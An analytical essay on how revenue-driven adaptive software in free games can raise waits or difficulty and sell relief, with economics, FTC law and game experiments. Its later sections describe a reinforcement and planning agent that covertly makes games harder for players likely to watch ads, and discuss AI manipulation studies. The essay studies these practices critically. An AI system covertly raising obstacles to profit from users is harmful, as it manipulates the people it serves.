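# Detecting adaptive systems that create obstacles and sell their removal

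## What it means to create an obstacle and sell its removal

Many free games let a player take a limited number of turns, then impose a wait and offer to end it for a small payment or, in some games, for watching an advertisement. The wait is an obstacle, which here means any difficulty, delay, interruption, limit or gap in information that a product puts in a user's way. A designer can set the length of the wait by hand, or software can set it for each player using records of who paid and who left. If the company has set the software to raise revenue, the software may lengthen the wait to do so, whether or not anyone at the company thought of it.

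Designers call an obstacle "fun pain" when they build it by hand and sell its removal. The term comes from Roger Dickey, a former manager at the games company Zynga. In its summary of one of Dickey's talks, the trade site Game Developer explains the term with Zynga's farming game FarmVille. A player had to click every square of a field to plant or harvest it, which was both enjoyable and a little annoying. Zynga then sold a tractor that worked four squares per click. Players bought such items eagerly, though the items were useful only because the game was tedious without them.

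Zynga also capped the time or clicks a player had in one session and sold a way past the cap. In Fortune's *Transcript* (2012) of a conference interview, Mark Pincus, Zynga's founder and chief executive, said the company introduced the cap to bring players back more often, since people can binge on a game. He called the revenue an "unintended consequence", because some players did not want to stop and paid to continue. Pincus was describing his own company and gave no supporting figures, but if his account is accurate, Zynga discovered the strategy by accident and kept it.

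Tuning the discomfort then became a job for data analysts. Ramin Shokrizade, a consultant on how games make money, described the reasoning that a player who is too comfortable will not spend, one who is too uncomfortable will "churn", or leave for good, and the most profitable level of annoyance lies somewhere in between. Shokrizade (2016), in *The Price of Frustration*, called that level mythical and pointed out that fewer than 2 percent of players ever paid. The figure is weak evidence for the claim, because a game can make a lot of money from a few heavy spenders. Still, the search for that level is easy to automate, and software can run it separately for each player.

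### Three conditions

An obstacle-and-relief strategy is a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that sets obstacles higher than it otherwise would because the company can sell their removal. Three things have to be true of the system that follows it:

1. It controls the obstacle. It picks the wait, the difficulty, the number of interruptions or the amount of information a user gets.
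2. Its reward, the number that training or tuning pushes upward, rises when a user buys relief.
3. The obstacle responds to the chance of a sale. It is higher than it would be if nobody could buy relief.

An obstacle can respond to sales even if it is the same for everyone. For example, a game company might set one waiting time for all its players and revise it every month based on sales, though this response is slower than adjusting the wait for each player.

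Many ordinary products charge to remove an obstacle without meeting all three conditions. A puzzle game may have a very hard level and a shop that sells hints. If the designers would have made the level just as hard without the shop, because people play to beat hard levels, then they didn't make it hard to sell hints. Other limits reflect real costs. A storage service that gives away a few gigabytes and charges for more has to pay for disks, so it would still limit storage, perhaps more tightly, if it had nothing to sell.

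Free and paid versions of the same software are harder to judge. Usually the company built the extra features to sell them. If it couldn't have sold them, it wouldn't have built them, and the user of the free version would be in the same position, so the company hasn't created an obstacle for her. It does create one when it takes something it already has and makes it worse. Shokrizade's example is the game Elder Scrolls Online, which gave players 60 spaces in a bag and 60 in a bank. After about five hours, Shokrizade had to destroy one valuable item to pick up another. A later "craft bag" stored unlimited crafting materials, but only for subscribers.

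### Damaged goods

Economists studied this kind of deliberate worsening long before game companies adopted it. Deneckere and McAfee named it in *Damaged Goods* (1996), which describes manufacturers intentionally damaging part of their output to charge different customers different prices. The standard example is a cheap laser printer that IBM introduced in 1990. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), a computer magazine found that it was the same machine as the expensive model, with a few extra chips to slow it down.

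Everyone can gain when a seller creates an obstacle and charges to remove it, even though the practice sounds wasteful. Suppose a printer maker has 50 office customers who would each pay up to $1,000 and 50 households who would each pay up to $400, ignoring production costs. If it sells only one model, its best price is $1,000, because selling to the offices alone brings in $50,000, while selling to everyone at $400 brings in $40,000. The households go without. Now the maker adds a slowed-down model, worth $350 to an office and $300 to a household. It sells the slow printer for $290 and cuts the price of the fast one to $930 to keep the offices from switching. Revenue rises to $61,000, each office saves $70, and each household gets a printer it values at $10 more than the price.

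The example works because slowness hurts the offices far more than the households. McAfee (2007) states the condition precisely in *Pricing Damaged Goods*. Let *v* be what a customer would pay for the full product, λ(*v*) what the same customer would pay for the damaged one, and *c* the cost of making either. Damaging the product is profitable if the ratio (λ(*v*) − *c*) / (*v* − *c*) falls as *v* rises, around the price the seller would charge if it sold only one version. Damage is never profitable if the damaged product is worth the same fraction of the full one to every customer. McAfee also tested consultants' claim that FedEx held back its cheaper second-day parcels so that they would not arrive too soon, by posting pairs of parcels from Pasadena to four destinations. Three of the second-day parcels sat in Los Angeles for a day and then travelled onward in one day, but the fourth did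 not wait, and McAfee called the results mixed.

On the theory alone, I think this is a weak defense of a game that lengthens its waits, since the households in the printer example gain because the slow model brings them into the market.

Everyone can already play a free game. Hahn (2002), in *Damaged Durable Goods*, noted that the welfare result reverses when the seller would otherwise have served all its customers with the good version. Hahn also found that damage does more harm when products last, because some buyers take the poor version early instead of waiting for the good one to get cheaper. The game company is left with an indirect defence, that income from players who pay keeps the game free for those who do not.

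### How a learning system could find the strategy

IBM's engineers knew they were slowing a printer, but three common methods of improving software could produce the same result without anyone deciding to.

The simplest adaptive system is the A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and keeps whichever scores better. Zynga's chief designer said in GamesBeat's *Zynga's chief designer shares tips learned from social games* that the company judged new features by a game's reach, retention and revenue, and watched those numbers in real time. A team might test a four-hour wait against a five-hour one and keep the five hours because revenue per player rose slightly. The next test would compare five hours with six. After a year, the wait could be twelve hours, even though no one had proposed that length. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll,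 Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises the similar possibility that repeated retraining and adjustment might push systems that recommend posts and videos toward manipulative strategies that raise profits, even if each round optimises only a short-term measure.

A bandit algorithm automates the testing. It is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because it chooses among options as a gambler chooses among machines. It keeps a running average of the reward from each option, usually picks the one with the highest average, and occasionally tries another in case the averages are wrong. A contextual bandit keeps separate estimates for different situations, so it can learn that a long wait sells best to players who have paid before and have just lost three times in a row. But it treats each choice in isolation. If the reward is a purchase within the hour, the algorithm doesn't count the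 loss of a player who deletes the game next week, so it may settle on obstacles harsh enough to hurt the company too.

A reinforcement learning system learns a policy that maximises a sum of rewards over time, usually written *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Such a policy can give up income today to earn more next month. It might keep a game easy for the first week, while the player becomes attached to it, and then raise the difficulty sharply. Counting later rewards can also restrain the system, since a player who has left buys nothing. Carroll and colleagues observed that some platforms were considering longer-term objectives partly to reduce clickbait, and warned that this change allows slower forms of manipulation that are harder to detect.

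A given system may still not find the strategy. It may have too little data or training, or get stuck on a policy that is merely adequate. Carroll and colleagues' evidence about deployed systems is indirect. Recommender companies have had to add explicit rules to push down angry posts and clickbait, as one would expect if their algorithms had learned to favour them.

### The no-sale comparison

The no-sale comparison is the question of what obstacle the system would set if the company could not sell its removal. It directly addresses the third condition. In an invented example, a game can make players wait ten minutes, one hour or six hours. It sells a skip for $2 and earns $1 in advertising income from each player who returns the next day.

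| Wait | Players who buy the skip | Players who return | Income per player with the sale | Income per player without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1% | 90% | $0.92 | $0.90 |
| 1 hour | 4% | 92% | $1.00 | $0.92 |
| 6 hours | 10% | 85% | $1.05 | $0.85 |

The most profitable wait is six hours if the company sells a way to skip it. Without that sale, the best wait is one hour, because a short break brings people back, which is the reason Pincus gave for Zynga's cap. The company can defend the first hour as good for retention, but the other five are there because it sells the skip.

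The answer depends on what we assume would happen without the sale. In the table, players who would have bought a skip wait patiently instead. If they all quit, income without the sale falls to $0.89, $0.88 and $0.75, and the best wait drops to ten minutes. A company might also respond to losing the sale by charging for the game or showing more advertisements, in which case the comparison is between two different businesses. The cleanest comparison changes only the reward for selling relief, which engineers inside the company can do by retraining the system. Making a game easier can also increase its income, as happened with at least one puzzle game.

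### When the strategy counts as manipulation

A system can fail the no-sale comparison openly, for example by showing users a countdown with a price beside it. Whether this is manipulation depends on which account of manipulation one accepts. Carroll and colleagues characterised manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. One way to look for this incentive is to draw a causal diagram and check whether a path runs from the system's action to its reward through the person's behaviour. Here, a longer wait frustrates the person, the frustration leads to a purchase, and the purchase raises the reward. An incentive alone is weak evidence that the system influences people this way, since it may never have learned to act on the incentive.

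Carroll and colleagues say a system has "intent" when it reliably acts on the incentive as part of what can be understood as reasoning or planning toward an objective. They make no claim about consciousness or moral status, and they hold the designers responsible whether or not the system has intent. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent. One proposal they discuss, from Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This is very close to the no-sale comparison. An investigator would cut the link between waiting and buying, retrain the system, and check whether the wait gets shorter. If it does, the system had the incentive and acted on it, but this doesn't show that it planned, because a bandit algorithm that only keeps averages would pass the same test.

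The comparison doesn't settle the question of covertness, which Carroll and colleagues define as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer. A countdown is fairly open, although the player may not know that other players get a shorter one. A level that has quietly become harder is more covert. GamesRadar+'s *How F2P games exploit your brain* reports Shokrizade's argument that if a game shifts subtly enough from rewarding skill to rewarding money, players keep spending because they believe they "just need a bit of help".

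Judging harm also requires a comparison, but a different one. By one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. The no-sale comparison shows what the system would have done, but not whether the player would have been better off. She might prefer the longer wait if it stops her playing all night. The choice of baseline is also contentious. For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues ask whether "no recommender" should mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

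Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Some define it as hidden influence. Susser and colleagues, quoted by Carroll and colleagues, describe it as intentionally and covertly exploiting weaknesses in someone's decision-making. That description fits the quietly hardened level but not the countdown. Others say that manipulation bypasses reason, which fits neither case well, because a player who faces a six-hour wait may be rational to pay a dollar. Robert Noggle's influential account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make people believe, want or feel something that falls short of the standards the manipulator accepts. *Interpersonal Manipulation* agrees that this account covers many standard cases but argues that it fails. Another view treats manipulation as a form of pressure, which most naturally fits an openly displayed obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's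 *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging as a manipulative tactic, along with making a person feel bad about herself and presenting a choice as the way to feel better.

Accounts of manipulation that depend on the manipulator's intentions are especially hard to apply to learning systems. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, places Noggle's account among them, and a bandit algorithm has no view about what a player ought to believe. Marcia Baron's position is easier to apply. For Baron, a manipulator need not be aware of intending to manipulate, so long as she intends some aim and is reckless about how she reaches it. A company that sets software to maximize revenue and never checks what it does to the obstacles could meet that description.

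### The legal tests in the United States

American consumer law avoids most of this argument because it does not define manipulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", with separate tests for unfairness and deception.

The FTC (1983) treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the agency judges it from the viewpoint of an ordinary member of that group. Not every omission is deceptive. If a company tells players that a game level is equally hard for everyone, but makes it harder for likely buyers, that would be a strong candidate for deception. If the company says nothing, the case is harder and would depend largely on what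 players reasonably assume. The agency also said it would look closely before bringing a case over cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily evaluate, because their sellers depend on repeat custom. A one-dollar skip is cheap and frequently bought, but the buyer cannot easily evaluate it without knowing how long the wait would otherwise have been.

A practice can be unfair even if it misleads no one. The FTC set out three tests for unfairness in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1994. The injury to consumers must be substantial, benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it, and consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. Frustration will not ordinarily pass the first test, because the agency gives little weight to emotional harm. Financial loss does, and a small loss to a large number of people can be enough.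 A company would make the damaged-goods defence under the second test, pointing to the benefit to everyone who plays for free.

Avoidability is probably the hardest part to prove against a game. The FTC's letter says that most unfairness cases concern sellers who create or exploit "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", which is narrower than an obstacle to playing. Its example of overt coercion is the Seventh Circuit case *Holland Furnace Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1961). Holland's salesmen took apart furnaces in people's homes, sometimes without permission, and refused to reassemble them when the owners asked. The court upheld the agency's order to stop. A homeowner with a furnace in pieces has few options, while a player facing a six-hour wait can close the game. She is less able to avoid the harm if she has already put months or money into the game, and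 less able still if she cannot tell that the system lengthened the wait to sell her the skip.

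## A puzzle game that earned more by getting easier

The company behind one popular free puzzle game gave easier puzzles to players who seemed likely to leave, and they played more and spent more. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyses the experiment, which covered about 330,000 players. The company had expected players to spend more when its puzzles were difficult, and a company that sells help with a hard game seems to have a reason to make the game harder.

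### What the game sold against each obstacle

The game resembles Candy Crush Saga. Players clear coloured pieces from a board by matching three or more, and each level has a goal, such as reaching a score within a fixed number of moves. Players must pass the levels in order, and the company sells relief from three obstacles.

| Obstacle | Free way past it | Paid relief |
|---|---|---|
| The level is hard | Try again, losing a life with each failure | An "extra", such as a booster that reduces the number of colours on the board |
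| The player has used up all five lives | Wait 30 minutes for each new life | A new life |
| A "gate" blocks the way after level 40 and every 20 levels from there | Wait five days | Passage for about $1 |

Players pay in coins. Everyone starts with 70 and can buy more with real money, spending about $4 per purchase on average. The company also shows video ads of 10 to 30 seconds between rounds, which give it a reason to keep people playing whether or not they buy coins. Players get no reward for watching the ads.

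Gates and lives work very differently as paid obstacles. Debeauvais (2016), in *Challenge and Retention in Games*, studied Jelly Splash, a puzzle game with the same five lives, 70 starting coins and gates every 20 levels. About 31 percent of players who reached its first gate quit there, against an average of 1.4 percent at ordinary levels. That gate also accounted for 42 percent of all first purchases. Running out of lives mattered much less. Although 43 percent of sessions ended with no lives left, only 20 percent of players who quit had none at the time, and only 23 percent of purchases came at that point. Debeauvais suggested that players who use up their lives may be more absorbed in the game.

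A gate is close to a damaged good, since the company has already built the levels behind it. Ascarza and colleagues explain the gates as a way to get players to spend, despite the number who leave. If the company could not sell passage, it would still lose players at each gate but earn nothing in return, so it would probably shorten the wait or drop it. The company behind Jelly Splash had another reason to use gates, because players could also open one by asking three Facebook friends for keys, which spread word of the game. That reason was weak in the game Ascarza and colleagues studied, where fewer than 10 percent of players had linked their Facebook accounts.

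### Why the correlations mislead

Ascarza and colleagues began by comparing the game's first 100 levels. They measured a level's difficulty by the average number of attempts players needed to pass it. They counted only players who reached level 100, because weaker players tend to drop out early and would have distorted the comparison between early and late levels.

Harder levels brought in more money. The correlation between a level's difficulty and the chance that a player spent money in a round was 0.553, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation. But difficulty correlated more strongly, at 0.880, with the share of players who reached a level and then left for good. The second correlation is partly due to players spending more rounds on hard levels, which gives them more chances to quit. Difficulty's correlation with the chance of leaving in any one round was 0.394.

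A company that looked only at the first of these numbers could conclude that it should make its levels harder, even if doing so reduced later sales. The levels may also differ in ways other than difficulty, so the company would need an experiment, rather than these correlations, to find out what would happen if it made a particular level easier.

### How the experiment worked

The company designed the experiment to keep experienced players from leaving and ran it for about 50 days. Players qualified if they had passed level 20 and played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. The company randomly assigned about 42 percent of them to dynamic difficulty adjustment and left the rest with the usual boards. Ascarza and colleagues had complete records of the 79 million rounds both groups played.

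Each level kept its goal, but treated players got a more favourable arrangement of pieces. Every midnight, the software counted the rounds each treated player had played in the past seven days and set the next day's boards to match. For players just under the limit of 20 rounds, pieces of the same colour were 20 percent more likely to appear together, and special pieces that clear several others at once were 10 percent more likely to appear. For players with fewer than five rounds, the increases were 100 percent and 45 percent, with two steps in between. A player who came back and played a lot therefore got harder boards again, though never harder than in the original game.

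On the first day, treated players won 51 percent of their rounds, while the others won 37 percent.

### What happened to play and spending

The first day gives the cleanest comparison, because the help each treated player got afterwards depended on how much she had played since then. Treated players averaged 6.8 rounds and 1.5 new levels passed that day, against 5.6 rounds and 0.8 levels in the other group. About 32.2 percent of treated players played again the next day, against 29.5 percent of the others, and a gap of two percentage points remained when Ascarza and colleagues counted everyone who returned within two weeks.

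The effect on sales depended on whether one counted by the round or by the day. As percentages of what the other group did, the changes were:

| What players did | Change in the chance per round | Change in the number of such rounds per player that day |
|---|---|---|
| Used an extra | −11% | +8% |
| Spent coins | −5% | +13% |
| Spent real money | No clear change | +21% |

Players with easier boards needed less help in each round, but treated players played 22 percent more rounds, which more than made up for the reduced need. The number of rounds with a payment rose by almost exactly as much as the total number of rounds, so the first day's extra income came mainly from people playing longer.

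Both columns cover the same players on the same day, but software rewarded for coins spent per round would have learned to keep the boards hard, while software rewarded for coins spent per day would have learned to make them easier.

The gains were still present after 30 days. Treated players had been active on about one more day than the others, had played about ten more rounds, and had reached level 44 on average instead of level 42. They had also spent more. The appendix to an earlier version of the study, Ascarza, Netzer and Runge's *Personalized Game Design for Improved User Retention and Monetization in Freemium Games* (2023), reports about 13 more purchases per 1,000 players, including roughly five for extras and five for gates. Total sales of extras therefore rose, even though players were less likely to use one in any given round.

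Ascarza and colleagues could only estimate the extra revenue, because the company disguised its sales figures and did not share its advertising income. They assumed $4.21 per purchase, $7 per thousand advertisements and one advertisement every five rounds. On those assumptions, 13 purchases per 1,000 players come to about 5.5 cents per player. The increase in play, which the appendix gives as 8.5 rounds after adjusting for players' earlier activity, adds about 1.2 cents of advertising revenue. The total is close to the 7 cents they report, with 82 percent from purchases. Elsewhere in the article they give 8 cents, with 79 percent from purchases and 21 percent from advertising. Columbia Business School's summary mistakenly presented those shares as growth rates, reporting that advertising revenue rose by 21 percent and purchase revenue by as much as 79 percent.

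### Momentum at the gate

Ascarza and colleagues argue that players pay for progress, so a player who has just passed several levels will be more willing to pay to keep going. Players who bought their way through a gate had passed more new levels that day than players who did not. The experiment also appeared to support the idea. Among players at a gate on the first day, those in the treated group were 18 percent more likely than those in the other group to spend real money on the gate in a given round, and 13 percent less likely to spend coins on extras.

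But the gate result is fragile. It grew stronger when Ascarza and colleagues counted only each player's first five rounds, but disappeared when they controlled for players' pre-experiment characteristics. One of those characteristics differed between the groups despite random assignment, as treated players started slightly closer to a gate, an average of 6.2 levels away instead of 6.5. Easier boards also changed which players reached the gates, so the players there may have differed between the groups.

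The evidence that treated players bought more passage through gates over the month is much firmer, and the result held after an adjustment for their distance from the next gate. Easier boards let players get further into the game, where the gates are, which could explain the extra sales even if nobody became more willing to pay on reaching a gate.

### Who responded most

The easier boards increased sales more when players were farther from the next gate. For players whose distance from it was one standard deviation above average, the effect on purchases was 55 percent larger. The effect on spending was also larger for players who had got through the first 20 levels quickly, by 40 to 60 percent for each standard deviation in speed.

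The easier boards increased play among players who had bought something before level 20 by about as much as among everyone else, but Ascarza and colleagues estimated that these early buyers brought in more than twice the additional revenue. Players who had been stuck on a level for many rounds also played more, but their spending rose by little more than the average, and they were the least profitable group to help.

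Software that used these results to decide whom to help would favour past buyers who were far from a gate. The results give less reason to help frustrated players, although they might seem to need help most.

### What a system that seeks revenue could learn from this

A system can raise revenue without raising difficulty. In this game, hard boards sold some extras but also drove away players who would have watched advertisements and bought things later. An auditor who finds that software made a game easier therefore cannot rule out that it is designed to sell relief from difficulty.

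A system that controls several obstacles may also ease one to sell relief from another. Software that set both the difficulty of the boards and the waits at the gates could make the boards easy up to level 40, so that more players reached the gate there, and then lengthen the wait. An auditor who measured only puzzle difficulty would record an improvement, even though players now faced a longer wait designed to make them pay to skip it. The no-sale comparison therefore has to cover all the obstacles together.

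The experiment was not a case of this. The company used a fixed rule that responded to how much people played, with no reward for sales, and it did not change the gates. The easier boards would probably pass the no-sale comparison too, because extra rounds bring in advertising money even when nobody buys anything.

### What happens when an obstacle gets harder

The company only lowered the difficulty, so the results do not show whether raising it for chosen players would have earned more or less. The experiment also covered only people who were playing little. Ascarza and colleagues expect that an easier game could put off players who want a challenge, and they do not know how players given the easier game would react if the company restored the original difficulty.

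*Price Discrimination and Big Data* (Pape, Helmers and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence on making a different obstacle harder. It studied a puzzle game with five lives and gates that cost $1 to open, or nothing if players had earned enough stars by playing well. The company removed this free route for a random group of players. Of those in this group who reached the gate at level 40, 10.6 percent paid real money to pass, compared with 7.7 percent of players who still had the free route. Another 28 percent of the group used their free starting coins, compared with 20 percent of the other players, which left them with fewer coins for later.

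Removing the free route did not stop more people at the gate, as about 51 percent got through, against 49 percent in the comparison group. The records cover only the 15 days after installation, so they may miss players who paid once and left later. Over those 15 days, though, making the gate harder to pass for free increased sales, so a company cannot assume that easing every obstacle will raise revenue.

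### Why games sell skips that few players buy

*Pay to (Not) Play* (Lundy, Raman and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that only 3.5 percent of mobile players spend any money in a game. Heavy spenders, known as "whales", bring in most of the revenue. Game designers often say they put players' happiness first, which is hard to reconcile with selling skips at prices so few players will pay.

Lundy and colleagues attribute this to players valuing an achievement more when it seems hard to get. If anyone can skip a two-day wait for a few cents, waiting two days no longer impresses anyone. In their model, a skip has price *p* and finishing the task has value *v*(*p*), which rises with the price up to a limit. Each player has a patience level γ between 0 and 1. Waiting gives her γ*v*(*p*), while skipping gives her *v*(*p*) − *p*, so she buys the skip if *p* is less than (1 − γ)*v*(*p*).

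In an invented example, let *v*(*p*) be twice the square root of the price in dollars. Of 100 players, 95 are patient (γ = 0.9) and five are impatient (γ = 0.2). At a price of $1, finishing the task is worth $2. The patient players wait and get $1.80 of value each, while the impatient ones buy the skip and are left with $1 each. If the price rises to $2.25, finishing is worth $3. Both groups make the same choices as before, but the patient players now get $2.70 each and the impatient ones 75 cents. The company's revenue rises from $5 to $11.25, and 95 players are better off while the five who pay are worse off.

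Lundy and colleagues prove that if enough players are patient, average happiness is highest at a price so high that almost nobody buys. The company has to accept lower average happiness to make any sales.

They also consider players who decide after every task whether to keep playing, and whose enjoyment does not depend on the exact price of a skip. They propose charging these players either the price that would earn the most from the current task or a ceiling that reflects the risk of losing the player, whichever is lower. Under certain assumptions about how patience and the tendency to quit vary, this rule earns at least 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of what the company could earn if it knew each player's patience exactly. In their simulations, the lower price usually earned more over time because more players stayed to buy again.

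Lundy and colleagues did not test their theoretical model on real players. A simpler explanation is that a few heavy spenders make high prices profitable, whatever everyone else feels. Pape and colleagues fitted a model of demand to players' actual choices and estimated that the best single price for gates would have raised profit by 340 percent, at the players' expense. Lundy and colleagues also fixed the wait and let the designer choose only the price of the skip, so their model cannot show whether a company would make players wait as long if it had no skip to sell.

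## A game agent that sets difficulty to maximise advertising

The Monetization Agent is a program that sets the difficulty of a mobile game for each player, one attempt at a time. Players can choose to watch an advertisement, called a rewarded advertisement, to get extra moves or another try. The program changes the game's difficulty but not what players must do to get this help. In *The Monetization Agent*, Chang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the program to maximise the number of advertisements each player watches before leaving for good, and how they tested it on new players of two commercial games.

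The researchers work at the University of Hong Kong and the Chinese technology company Tencent, whose marketing business supported the project through a research programme. They began with the assumption that difficulty sells advertisements, so the software did not have to discover this. But difficulty also drives players away, and free games often lose more than 80 percent of new players within two days. The software had to work out which players to make the game harder for, and when.

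Game companies already make this trade-off by hand. Korbut's *How to work with difficulty in hybrid puzzles* describes how the publisher SayGames releases levels early and then studies how often players fail, quit, use boosters and watch rewarded advertisements. According to *Minibal* (2026), dynamic difficulty adjustment usually aims to keep players challenged but not overwhelmed. Chang and colleagues used the technique to maximise advertising instead.

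### Acting on a belief about the player

Chang and colleagues model the game as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of possible states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in a given state leads to each next state, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

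In a POMDP, the program cannot observe the whole state. It receives observations that are more likely in some states than in others, and uses them to update a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Operations researchers developed the mathematics, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied it to problems in artificial intelligence.

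The games fit this framework as follows:

| Part of the process | In the two games |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | The player's type, which combines skill and tolerance of advertisements |
| Visible state | The current level and the number of attempts at it |
| Action | A random seed, which fixes the difficulty of the next attempt |
| Observation | Whether the player wins, watches an advertisement or quits |
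| Reward | 1 if the player watches an advertisement, otherwise 0 |

A random seed is a number that software uses to generate a random-looking arrangement, such as the order in which pieces appear. The same seed always gives the same arrangement, and some arrangements are easier to beat than others. The agent can therefore make a level harder by changing the seed, without changing the level's goal or rules.

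The agent gets no reward when a player wins or enjoys the game. It benefits from keeping her in the game only because she stops watching advertisements when she leaves.

If a player's type does not change, the agent can update its belief with Bayes' rule. Let *b*(*k*) be the probability that she is of type *k*, and *P*(*o* | *k*, *a*) the chance that a player of that type produces observation *o* after action *a*. The new belief is

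*b*(*k*) × *P*(*o* | *k*, *a*) ÷ Σ*ⱼ* *b*(*j*) × *P*(*o* | *j*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all types.

Advertising systems had used POMDPs before. *Learning to Infer User Hidden States for Online Sequential Advertising* (2020) describes one that inferred people's hidden interest in a product from what they clicked and bought, then chose which advertisements to show. That system could try to increase a shopper's interest, but the Monetization Agent can also create the difficulty that makes an advertisement worth watching.

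### From play records to a table on the phone

Chang and colleagues fitted a model of how players behave and used it to plan the agent's actions. They did not let the agent learn by trial and error on live players because standard reinforcement learning needs too much data, and a bandit algorithm would lose too many players while it tried bad options.

For each type of player, the model gives the probability of winning, watching an advertisement and quitting. Each probability has the logistic form 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is a weighted sum of factors such as difficulty. The weights can be inspected. For example, a large positive weight on difficulty in the formula for quitting would mean that harder levels make that type of player more likely to quit.

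The records contain neither the players' types nor the difficulty of each seed, so the researchers first estimated both from wins and losses using expectation-maximisation. This method alternates between estimating how likely each player is to belong to each type and refitting the model with those probabilities as weights. The researchers then fitted the formulas for watching and quitting. They also tuned how a "reference difficulty" changes over time, which suggests that the model compares each level with what the player is used to.

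Chang and colleagues chose seeds using a planning method that David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010). The planner draws a possible player type from the current belief, simulates that player's future under different choices, and repeats this many times to find which choice leads to the most advertisements. Silver and Veness designed the method to run while an agent is acting, but a game cannot stop for long calculations between attempts, so Chang and colleagues ran it in advance and stored the best seed for each of a grid of beliefs. The lookup table takes up a few megabytes, small enough for a phone. During play, the software only has to update its belief and look up the seed.

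### Easy first, then hard for those who watch

The agent learned a policy with two stages. It starts new players on easier levels, which keeps them in the game and gives it time to learn their types. Once it is fairly certain of a player's type, it raises the difficulty for players who are receptive to advertisements, but not for those who dislike advertisements or are easily frustrated. Chang and colleagues call the second stage "cultivation" and say that its harder levels are meant to induce players to watch advertisements.

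An invented example shows why a program might arrive at this policy. Suppose players are either receptive or averse, and a player who stays after the current round will watch five more advertisements on average.

| Player and round | Watches an advertisement | Quits | Expected advertisements, now and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive, easy | 20% | 2% | 0.20 + 0.98 × 5 = 5.10 |
| Receptive, hard | 50% | 5% | 0.50 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.25 |
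| Averse, easy | 5% | 2% | 0.05 + 0.98 × 5 = 4.95 |
| Averse, hard | 10% | 30% | 0.10 + 0.70 × 5 = 3.60 |

A hard round gains 0.15 advertisements if the player is receptive and loses 1.35 if she is averse. The loss is nine times the gain, so a hard round increases the expected number of advertisements only when the agent puts the probability that she is receptive above 0.9.

The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the player is receptive and gives her an easy round. If she watches an advertisement, the belief rises to 0.8, because a receptive player is four times as likely to watch one. This is still too low for a hard round, so the agent gives her another easy one. If she watches an advertisement again, the belief rises to 0.94 and the agent makes the game harder. Staying in the game does not change the belief at this stage, since both types of player quit easy rounds equally often.

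She might reasonably expect accepting help to make her game easier. It does for that round, but the agent also uses it as evidence for giving her harder rounds. The agent may also be wrong about her. An averse player has a 1 in 400 chance of watching advertisements in both of her first two easy rounds, and if she does, she will face a hard round with a 30 percent chance of quitting. A player who stays but turns down the advertisements can get her easy rounds back. If watching and quitting are independent, the agent's belief falls below 0.9 after she does this in three hard rounds.

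If the company cared only about keeping players, it would give both types easy rounds, because both quit less often when rounds are easy. In the example, a receptive player gets hard rounds only because she is likely to watch an advertisement. Real players may also quit because a game is too easy, so a company that wanted only to keep them might choose moderate difficulty.

### What happened in the two games

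The researchers randomly assigned new players to the agent or to the game's original difficulty. The table gives the agent's results relative to the original design at three milestone levels. Survival is the share of players still in the game at each level.

| Measure | Game | Level 1 | Level 300 | Level 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total advertisements | A | −11.4% | +18.9% | +23.6% |
| Total advertisements | B | −77.0% | +3.1% | +7.0% |
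| Survival | A | +5.4% | +204.9% | Not available |
| Survival | B | +32.8% | +297.3% | Not available |

The agent reduced advertisements at the start, especially in Game B, but more than made up for them later. About three times as many players reached level 300 in Game A as under the original design, and about four times as many in Game B. Ratios this large can come from small percentages. For instance, if 2 percent of players reached level 300 of Game B under the original design, about 8 percent would have reached it with the agent. Chang and colleagues give only relative changes in their two-page abstract, without the number of players or margins of error.

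Survival to a given level also reflects both how long people keep playing and how quickly they progress. People pass easier levels in fewer attempts, so a player can reach level 300 without spending more time in the game.

Advertisements rose much less than survival did. In Game B, survival was already a third higher at level 1. If that lead never shrank, players with the agent went through at least a third more levels on average by level 300 but watched only 3 percent more advertisements in total, and so fewer per level. The agent may have made many levels easier, or kept more of the players who rarely watch advertisements, or both. An auditor who looked only at averages could conclude that the agent had made the game easier, even if it had made it harder for receptive players.

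The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from raising the difficulty. The agent chose seeds only in the early part of play, after which everyone got the original design. Some of the later advertisement views may have come from more players remaining in the game. An easier game had already earned more in the experiment by Ascarza and colleagues, which never raised difficulty above the original. A third group given easy levels at the start, regardless of player type, would have separated the effect of raising difficulty from that of keeping more players. Without that group, the main evidence that the agent makes the game harder in order to sell relief is the researchers' own account of the policy, which they are well placed to give because they built the lookup table.

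### Is it manipulation?

The agent meets all three conditions for an obstacle-and-relief strategy. It controls the difficulty, its reward rises when a player takes the relief, and it raises the difficulty for players likely to take it.

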